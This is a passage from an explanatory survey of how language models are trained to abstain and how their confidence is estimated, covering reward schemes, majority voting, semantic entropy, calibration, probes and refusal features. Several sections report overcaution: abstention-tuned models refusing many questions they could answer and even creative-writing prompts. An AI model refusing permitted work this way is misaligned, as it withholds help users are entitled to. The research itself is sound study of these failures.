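Developers can use the blind guess deliberately by making "I don't know" the best response to an unfamiliar question. One method, R-Tuning, does so with labels. In the version used by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right. Their own method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They also tried a reward that treated abstaining as an error. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, without access to documents:

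| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Abstaining scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two reinforcement-learning results agree with the 2024 experiments on Llama 2. In one, the model stopped abstaining altogether when abstaining earned no more reward than an error. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a range of leading models and also found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made them worse at abstaining. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

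A middle reward for abstaining can also teach the model to abstain on everything. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced this to how the training compares responses. The model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. If six responses are wrong and two abstain, both abstentions score above the average and become more likely. Early in training, enough groups contain only errors and abstentions to push the model towards abstaining in general. Once every response is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward and learning stops.

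Their remedy is to reward abstention only when none of the sampled answers to a question is right. Before that, they train on half of the questions with a plain reward for right answers, so that the model learns to answer what it can. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the two steps together raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of right answers from 38.7% to 42.7% and cut its share of wrong ones from 55.3% to 16.7%. When they used the plain reward for all the questions in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model still produces.

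Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, changed the quantity that training maximises. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, which is p_S + c × p_F if success earns 1, abstaining earns c and an error earns 0. (Here p_S, p_F and p_E are the probabilities of success, abstention and error.) Their alternative is

(1 − c) × ln p_S + c × ln(1 − p_E)

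Suppose a model abstains almost always and succeeds 0.1% of the time, with c at 0.4. Replacing enough abstentions with successes to double its success rate would raise the average reward by only 0.0006, which is a weak training signal. The same change would raise the logarithmic version by 0.42.

Qwen3 4B was trained this way on mathematics problems, with an instruction in each prompt about how cautious to be. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the most cautious instruction cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% while lowering the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have abstained on at least 73% of the problems under that instruction.

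### Refusing questions the model could answer

Other methods lose many more right answers. Gao and colleagues used R-Tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The original model answered 81.7% of these correctly. After R-Tuning, it answered 10.3% correctly and abstained on 87.8%. It had evidently learned to abstain even on many questions it could answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that abstention learned through instruction tuning transfers poorly to other subjects and models.

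*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that combines retrieved documents with a model's own knowledge, shows more clearly which questions get refused. In its tests of two models, tuning with a method called Trust-Align lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger. After tuning, the smaller model abstained on 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which the untuned version had answered correctly. That is not far below the untuned version's overall accuracy, so the tuned model chose what to refuse only slightly better than chance. However, Trust-Align was designed for different tasks, and models tuned with it may choose better on those.

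Becker and colleagues' main method for removing unknown facts had a similar drawback. One existing test includes questions made unanswerable by replacing some nouns with invented concepts. The method raised the share of these questions that Qwen3 4B refused from 51% to 79%. But 37% of the model's refusals were of answerable questions, compared with 32% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of those 30 were requests for creative writing, where missing facts should rarely matter.

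The prompt alone can cause needless refusals too. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on questions for which they had chosen an "Unknown" option, this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If they guessed only when they didn't know the answer, they knew about a third of the answers. When a model answers "I don't know" every time, the cause may therefore be the options in the prompt as well as missing knowledge.

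### Setting the level of caution

In theory, a developer could adjust how often a model abstains by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 should make answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

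Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, trained three models with TruthRL at each of these rewards and found that the choice of reward gave very little control over how often the models answered. In eight of nine combinations of model and data set, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B answered 46% of questions when the reward for abstaining was +0.5 and 38% when it was −0.5, the opposite of the intended effect.

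This may be partly because a blind guess on an open question is almost always wrong and so earns close to −1, less than any of the three rewards for abstaining. Changing the reward within that range should therefore affect only questions that are partly familiar. In the Llama 2 experiment, by contrast, one reward for abstaining was higher than what a blind guess earned and the other was lower.

Zhang and colleagues also compared TruthRL with a filter that withheld the original model's answers when its samples disagreed too much in meaning. At the same rate of abstention, about 84% of the questions each method declined were ones the original model had got wrong. TruthRL's advantage therefore came from giving more right answers, not from choosing better which questions to decline. The researchers then trained models for accuracy alone and withheld answers using a separate confidence estimate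 based on the model's internal activity. At the same rate of abstention, the error rate among the remaining answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. A developer can also change the threshold of such a filter without retraining the model.

Another option is to train the model to state its confidence and let the user decide what to do with the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this by subtracting a penalty called the Brier score from the usual reward. If the model states confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². When the true chance of being right is p, the best choice is to state q = p, which earns p² on average. A blind four-way guess averages about 0.06 with a stated confidence of 25%, but −0.36 with a stated confidence of 90%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the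 answer most likely to be right, so its best fallback on an unfamiliar question is a guess with low stated confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions with supporting paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs so that the answer was sometimes missing. With the new reward, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was nearly the same at 62% and 63%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with the new reward, 46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 40 for the base model. The new reward thus made stated confidence more reliable on unfamiliar tasks, but still much less reliable than on the kind of question used in training.

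## Estimating confidence by sampling the same question repeatedly

The agreement among a model's sampled answers to the same question gives an estimate of its confidence without further training. Researchers first used repeated sampling to choose a better answer, and later to judge whether any of the answers could be trusted.

### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting for problems that a model solves step by step. The model writes several solutions, sampled at a temperature above zero. Software then ignores the reasoning, counts the final answers and returns the most common one:

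returned answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

where aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, and the bracket counts 1 if that answer equals a and 0 if it does not. On AQuA and GSM8K, two sets of mathematics word problems, voting raised the accuracy of the larger models by 12 to 18 percentage points over greedy decoding. For PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rise on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples, and diminishing returns after that.

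An answer can win the vote with fewer than half of the samples. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that several lines of reasoning often lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and makes each of seven different mistakes 10% of the time. Any one solution is probably wrong, but in 40 samples the right answer should appear about 12 times and each wrong one about four times, so the most common answer will usually be right.

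Voting lowers accuracy on a question when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 40%, a single sample is right 30% of the time, while a vote over very many samples is almost never right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples, which can be true of the average over a whole test but not of a question like this one.

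Voting also produces an answer when the model's samples are random guesses. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 birthdays, 40 samples will contain a repeated date about 89% of the time, and a repeated date will win the vote despite having only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. However, the winning date will typically have only two or three of the 40 votes, which is a clear warning that the answer is unreliable. For unfamiliar questions, this vote share is more useful than the winning answer.

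### Checking a passage against other samples

Voting works only when answers are short enough to count, so it fails on text such as biographies, which contain dozens of claims and hardly ever match between samples. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) instead scores one passage sentence by sentence against other passages sampled from the same prompt. If someone studied in Leeds according to the first passage, but in Oslo, Madrid and Leeds according to the other three, the sentence about Leeds is suspect. The method uses only the model's text, so it needs no reference database and works on models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

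The test set consisted of 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people with Wikipedia entries. Human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences in these passages for accuracy. SelfCheckGPT picked out false sentences better than the methods it was compared with, including some that used token probabilities. The best variant used a language model to compare each sentence with each sample, so checking a ten-sentence passage against 20 samples takes 200 further requests. The method also gives each sentence a single score, even if half of the sentence is true.

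Comparing sampled responses to detect errors works much less well on mathematics than on biographies. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) measured how well two variants of this method ranked passages by accuracy. Both scored about 74 out of 100 on the biographies, but only 5 and 17 on a set built from AIME competition problems. One possible reason is that two correct solutions may share few steps, so a difference between them is weak evidence of a mistake. Majority voting avoids this problem by comparing only the final answers.

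### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures the spread of answers after grouping them by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely in the journal *Nature*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. The *Nature* study used ten, at temperature 1.
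2. Compare each answer with one member of every existing group, and ask whether each of the two entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. GPT-3.5 made these judgements with the question in view, because "Paris" on its own does not assert anything.
3. If the entailment holds both ways, add the answer to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
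4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
5. Compute the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

The two-way test stops a vague answer from linking answers that conflict. "3 July" and "9 August" both entail "in the summer", so a one-way test could put all three in the same group. But the two-way test can be too strict. When the researchers asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some replies gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer.

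Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities. For these, Farquhar and colleagues use a "discrete" version in which P(c) is simply the share of samples that fall in the group. They found that it performs about as well. With ten answers, it gives these values:

| Split of ten answers | Contribution of each group | Semantic entropy (nats) | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
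| 9, 1 | 0.095 + 0.230 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 5, 3, 1, 1 | 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.230 + 0.230 | 1.17 | 50% |
| All different | 10 × 0.230 | 2.30 | 10% |

A group with half the answers contributes −0.5 × ln 0.5, or 0.347, to the semantic entropy. Unlike the largest group's share, semantic entropy also depends on how the remaining answers divide. Ten answers split 5 and 5 have the same largest share as ten split 5, 3, 1 and 1, but the 5 and 5 split has a lower entropy, 0.69.

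Abstentions need separate treatment because ten replies of "I don't know" have a semantic entropy of zero. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4, they therefore set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half of the replies contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

### How well agreement predicts correctness

The *Nature* study tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five sets: trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real search queries, and simple arithmetic problems. The researchers withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, so the models had to rely on memory. For each question, they sampled one extra answer at a temperature of 0.1, treated it as the model's actual reply, and had GPT-4 judge whether it was right.

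The main result is an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. Entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.691, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687.

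An AUROC of 0.79 still means that the method ranks about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. The method cannot avoid some of these errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time shows no variation to detect. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations, such as when a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, G12D.

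The researchers also adapted semantic entropy to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The researchers checked 150 claims from these biographies by hand and found 45 false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times, giving 2,700 answers in all. Semantic entropy, averaged over the six questions, identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. Asking specific questions keeps the answers comparable, whereas regenerated biographies might cover different topics, such as the person's family in one version and her career in the next.

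For some uses, a confidence score should also match the actual chance of being right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested this with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They asked OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. More frequent answers were more often right for every model. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the two rates were roughly equal, so an answer that appeared in 60% of the samples was right about 60% of the time. The models' stated confidence, however, was consistently too high.

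The SimpleQA test grouped answers by matching text, which probably counted some rewordings as disagreement. The questions were also unusually hard for these models, since each was included only if an OpenAI model had answered it incorrectly at least once. Agreement might therefore be more reliable on ordinary questions than this test suggests.

Tests on somewhat newer models give similar figures. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts from four models at temperature 0.7 and computed the entropy of the answers. The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.51 to 0.77) because the model made few mistakes.

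The AUROC was 0.68 for word problems, 0.66 for multiple-choice questions and 0.96 for instructions such as "List 3 colors as a JSON array with exactly 3 items". For the instructions, the researchers recorded only whether each reply obeyed the rule, so they measured the spread of right-or-wrong marks rather than of the replies themselves. The other two figures are therefore a better guide to ordinary use, where nobody has marked the replies.

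A confidence score can also have a high AUROC if it reflects only how hard each question is, and not which answers are right. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Difficulty was spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each answer's chance of being right was 1 minus the difficulty. A score equal to this chance was the same for all ten answers to a question, yet it had an AUROC of 0.83. The paper did not test sampling methods on real models, but the same point applies to semantic entropy, which gives one number for the whole question. If ten sampled answers split 5, 3, 1 and 1, the entropy is 1.17 whichever answer is being scored. The share of samples that agree with a particular answer does vary, from 50% for the most common answer to 30% for the next and 10% for each of the others.

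There is direct evidence that semantic entropy partly tracks difficulty. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured a problem's difficulty by the share of other models that got it wrong. Semantic entropy correlated with difficulty at about 0.51 on both of the competition mathematics sets they tested, and at 0.40 and 0.48 when they counted only the problems that the model itself had solved. A model's answers may therefore vary on a hard problem even when its main answer is right, and a filter based on semantic entropy would discard some of those right answers. Solution length correlated with difficulty about as well, at 0.57 and 0.49, and needs only one sample.

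### Agreement before and after post-training

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call a model semantically calibrated if, on average over many questions, the share of its answers that agree matches the chance that those answers are right. For example, when 70% of its answers to a question agree, they should have a 70% chance of being right. The researchers found that most base models come close, although pretraining scores only how well a model predicts the next token.

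Their explanation extends the argument that Kalai and colleagues made about pretraining. Suppose that on all the questions where a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on whether the favourite is right is

−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats

Lowering the confidence from 70% to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no such adjustment of its confidence would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

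An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it has to change the probability of the first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". This is feasible for a question about a capital city, but not for a problem whose answer appears only after a page of working. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to predict a model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

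One study ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems. For each question, it took 50 samples at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. The small models were less accurate, and their answers varied correspondingly more.

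Many post-trained models were overconfident, meaning their answers agreed with each other more often than they were right. In one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration stayed fairly good after supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining. Calibration became much worse after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two responses. Rewarding right answers could have the same effect, because it encourages a model to give its most likely answer every time, even if that answer is probably wrong.

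Step-by-step reasoning had the opposite effect on base models, making them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a weak plurality of the samples. An answer that appeared in 40% of samples would therefore be much more than 40% likely to be right. Majority voting helps most on problems like these.

Post-training does not always spoil calibration, since o1-preview had been trained with reinforcement learning and still did best in the test by Wei and colleagues. Agreement between samples can also remain useful for ranking answers when its percentages are no longer accurate. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of ten samples that matched the model's greedy answer, before and after Google fine-tuned PaLM to follow instructions. On clear questions from Natural Questions, the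 AUROC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. The model also became more accurate, so the share of questions it could answer while staying 80% accurate rose from 45% to 71%.

Models can also be trained directly for calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers to each question and combines two rewards, one for correct answers and one for agreement among the samples, but only to the extent that agreement tracks correctness. Unlike the Brier-score training by Damani and colleagues, the method does not ask the model to state its confidence.

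The sampling temperature also affects calibration, because lowering it raises agreement without changing the information stored in the model. Cole and colleagues sampled at 0.5, Arana and colleagues at 0.7, and the other studies discussed so far mostly at 1, so 80% agreement does not indicate the same level of confidence in all of them.

### How many samples are enough

Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one, and grouping them by meaning adds more. The *Nature* procedure compares 45 pairs of answers, each in both directions, if all ten differ in meaning, but only nine pairs if they all agree.

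Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. The table below shows how the AUROC of sampled agreement rose with the number of samples in experiments by Cole and colleagues. The second row uses questions that human raters had judged ambiguous.

| Questions | 3 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 0.811 | 0.826 | 0.830 |
| Ambiguous | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.815 | 0.821 |

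Small samples mainly miss rare disagreement. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will produce five matching answers in a row 59% of the time, and ten in a row 35% of the time. Semantic entropy estimated from ten samples also cannot exceed 2.30 nats, although an even spread over 365 birthdays has an entropy of 5.9 nats. This underestimate matters less because ten different answers are already the strongest possible warning. Arana and colleagues similarly conclude that, with five samples, the most informative distinction is between full agreement and any disagreement.

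*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) presents a method that gets more information from each sample. It starts with a range of plausible answer distributions and narrows that range as samples arrive. It also uses the probability of each sampled text as a minimum for the probability of its meaning. If the first reply has a probability of 0.9, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.9, so the answers can't vary much in meaning. Simple counting gives no information from a single sample, because there is no other answer to compare it with.

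The method can stop sampling early on easy questions and continue on hard ones. It matched the *Nature* method's detection performance with 59% as many samples, or about six instead of ten, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. Other researchers avoid repeated sampling by training probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activity.

### Changing the wording

Rewording a question can change the distribution of a model's answers. Pretraining has no separate step that ensures two sentences with the same meaning lead to the same answer. The model may confidently complete a phrasing that closely resembles a sentence in the training text, but guess when given another phrasing.

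Suppose a model gives a certain name 90% of the time under one wording of a question and 30% of the time under two others. Someone who repeats the first wording will see 90% agreement however many samples they take. The average over the three wordings is 50%, which is arguably a better measure of how firmly the model links the question's meaning to that name. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, define the distribution for a meaning in this way, as

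Q(c) = (1/m) Σ Q(tᵢ)

where t₁ to tₘ are the possible wordings of the question c, and Q(tᵢ) is the answer distribution for wording i. The formula treats all wordings as equally likely. In practice one samples a few, such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?", and pools the answers.

To see whether this helps, the researchers kept the total number of samples fixed and divided them among different numbers of paraphrases. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. These are the AUROCs of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5:

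| Total samples | Wordings | Answers per wording | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.756 | 0.602 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.803 | 0.620 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.801 | 0.611 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 0.831 | 0.624 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.820 | 0.633 |

Six answers to six wordings of a question did at least as well as twelve answers to one wording. On Natural Questions, though, the gains were small and the scores were not far above chance. Cox and colleagues got better results from their own measure, which represents each answer as a point in space and measures how far the points spread, so similar answers count as a smaller disagreement than unrelated ones. Dividing twelve samples among four wordings raised that measure's score from 0.835 to 0.874 on TriviaQA and from 0.692 to 0.711 on Natural Questions.

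Raising the temperature is another way to get more varied answers, but in these tests it improved the confidence estimate only by making the answers less accurate. Paraphrasing improved the estimate without reducing accuracy. Adding irrelevant tokens to the question or changing the system message also helped, though less.

Paraphrasing the question helped much more after post-training. With twelve samples of a single wording, the measure had an AUROC of 0.875 on TriviaQA for the Llama 2 base model and 0.792 for the chat version. Using six wordings raised the base model's AUROC only slightly, to 0.881, but raised the chat model's to 0.836, which closed about half of the gap between them. The same was true on Natural Questions.

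Cox and colleagues take this as evidence that base models generalise well from wording to meaning and that post-training may undo some of that generalisation. Another of their results supports only part of this conclusion. With two wordings and six answers to each, about 17% of the total spread should lie between the wordings if wording makes no difference. On TriviaQA the figure was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model, so both are sensitive to wording, the chat model only slightly more.

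Newer models can also be sensitive to how a question is presented. Bao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice problem about a complex number, which it solved, and then seven versions of the same problem. It chose the correct option, E, for two versions and option A for three, and gave no readable answer for the other two. Only four of the 21 possible pairs of replies agreed, or 19%. However, the two versions without a readable answer went well beyond paraphrasing, since one was a dialogue between Alice and Bob and the other was in Chinese. Among the other five versions, four of the ten pairs agreed.

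On the two sets of competition problems, disagreement across reworded versions of a question correlated slightly better with difficulty than semantic entropy did, at 0.56 and 0.53. But rewording may also add a hint, drop a detail or put the question in a form the model handles badly. Some of the extra spread in answers then comes from the rewording itself, so the paraphrases need checking before anyone treats that spread as uncertainty about the facts.

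### Questions with more than one reading

Paraphrases keep the meaning of a question fixed, but some questions have no fixed meaning to begin with. Cole and colleagues separate uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is clear. In symbols,

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) × P(d | q)

where q is the question, a is an answer, and the sum runs over the possible readings d. For a model that knows both capitals, an even split between Tbilisi and Atlanta comes entirely from P(d | q). An even split between two invented birthdays comes from P(a | d), so clarifying the question will not reduce it.

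According to earlier work cited by Cole and colleagues, more than half of the questions in an open version of Natural Questions are underspecified. People who type such questions usually believe they have been clear, but "Where is the world cup going to be?" may call for a country or a list of cities, and the answer to "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" depends on the year.

The researchers prompted PaLM to restate an ambiguous question in a more specific form before answering it. Given "Where does the new fallout game take place?", it might first produce "Where does *Fallout 76* take place?" and then answer "Appalachia". They took ten samples and compared only the final answers. They counted an answer as right if it was correct under any reading that human annotators had listed.

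| Questions | AUROC of the text's probability | AUROC of sampled agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Ambiguous | 0.731 | 0.821 |
| Missing a date | 0.757 | 0.797 |
| Missing a place | 0.759 | 0.800 |

The probability of the reply was as good a guide as agreement among ten samples on clear questions, and took much less computation. Agreement was clearly better on ambiguous questions. Part of the reason may be that replies to these questions included a restatement of the question. A long restatement lowers the probability of the whole text even if the model gives the answer itself a high probability, while agreement among samples depends only on the answer. These results come from a single model, released by Google in 2022.

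Agreement was far less useful for telling whether a question was ambiguous. The best method Cole and colleagues tried classified 58% of questions correctly, while calling every question ambiguous would have scored 53%. Scattered answers therefore don't necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact. A system can rephrase the question once for each plausible reading and sample again. If the answers within each version now agree, it makes sense to give the answer for each reading or ask which one the user meant, since "I don't know" would withhold something the model can supply.

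## Confidence in the model's internal activity and in its own words

Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence from its outputs, which requires generating several answers. If a model already computes something like its own chance of being right, one run should be enough to read it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of getting such an estimate. In the first, a model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true, and the probability it gave to "true", called P(True), served as its confidence. Larger models did this better, and models also improved when they were shown several of their own sampled answers before judging one of them.

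In the second, the researchers trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any particular answer. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there. They rose when the prompt included a relevant source, or a hint for a mathematical word problem. The models had therefore learned more than a fixed rating of how hard each topic is, though they may have learned only that questions with a document attached tend to be easier.

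### Reading uncertainty with a probe

A linear probe leaves the model unchanged and reads h, the list of numbers that represents one token at one layer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, so the probe can succeed only if the model's activity already contains the information in an accessible form.

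In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning, whereas many earlier probes were trained on answers labelled right or wrong. For each training question, they recorded the model's internal activity while it generated one greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups, at the cut-off that made the values within each group as similar as possible, and trained the probe to predict a question's group from the recorded activity. Training requires no answer key, and the finished probe needs only one run of the model, compared with five to ten for sampling.

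The probe could predict the spread from the model's internal activity at the last token of the answer, and also at the last token of the question. A system could therefore check whether a model is likely to answer consistently before the model writes anything.

In tests on five open models, the entropy probes detected wrong answers to new kinds of question better than probes trained on correctness, although sampling several answers worked better than either. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the spread of sampled answers is easier to predict from the model's internal activity because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. Like semantic entropy itself, the probe cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

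A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could tell from the activity at many positions in Google's Gemma 3 27B whether an answer was right. At some of those positions, changing the activity did not affect the model's stated confidence. To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its activity and see whether its behaviour changes.

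### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this for basketball players, films, cities and songs. They asked two sizes of Gemma 2 for facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

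h ≈ b + Σ aⱼ dⱼ

Here dⱼ is a pattern, usually called a feature, aⱼ is its strength, and b is a constant. Across all four categories, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men" activated the second.

Adding a multiple of a feature to h artificially strengthens that feature. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined to answer some of them without any intervention. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the network so that it could no longer produce this feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only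 slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown.

These features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, normally fetch a fact from the last token of the name. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even for known names. The feature therefore seems both to make refusal more likely and to weaken the recall of facts.

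Adding random features served as a control, but the additions were about twice the overall size of the activity, so smaller changes might do little. The effects on refusal were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, yet those features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning taught the chat model to use a signal the base model already had. This would help explain why, in experiments by Kang and colleagues, "I don't know" labels taught a model when to abstain only if they matched the gaps in the base model's knowledge. Randomly placed labels would not correlate with the signal, so training would not connect it to refusals.

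Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which refusal is the default:

1. A user's question activates features that lead the model to say it lacks the information to answer.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities.
3. Those features suppress the refusal features, and the model answers "Basketball".

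For an unknown name, such as Michael Batkin, the second step doesn't happen and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model said fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

A partly familiar name can switch off a model's refusal to answer even when the model doesn't know the requested fact. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The known-entity features were active, though less so than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer once the researchers had suppressed them enough. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, who is less famous than Karpathy.

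This account of refusal is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity.

Other features may reflect doubt about the particular answer. Ferrando and colleagues took the questions that a small Gemma chat model did not decline and looked for features whose strength differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73, measured before the model began to answer. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on statements like one saying that a fire's cause was still under investigation, so it seems to represent missing information in general.

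### Whether confidence affects the decision to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use a more general kind of confidence when deciding whether to answer or abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and ran the study in four phases.

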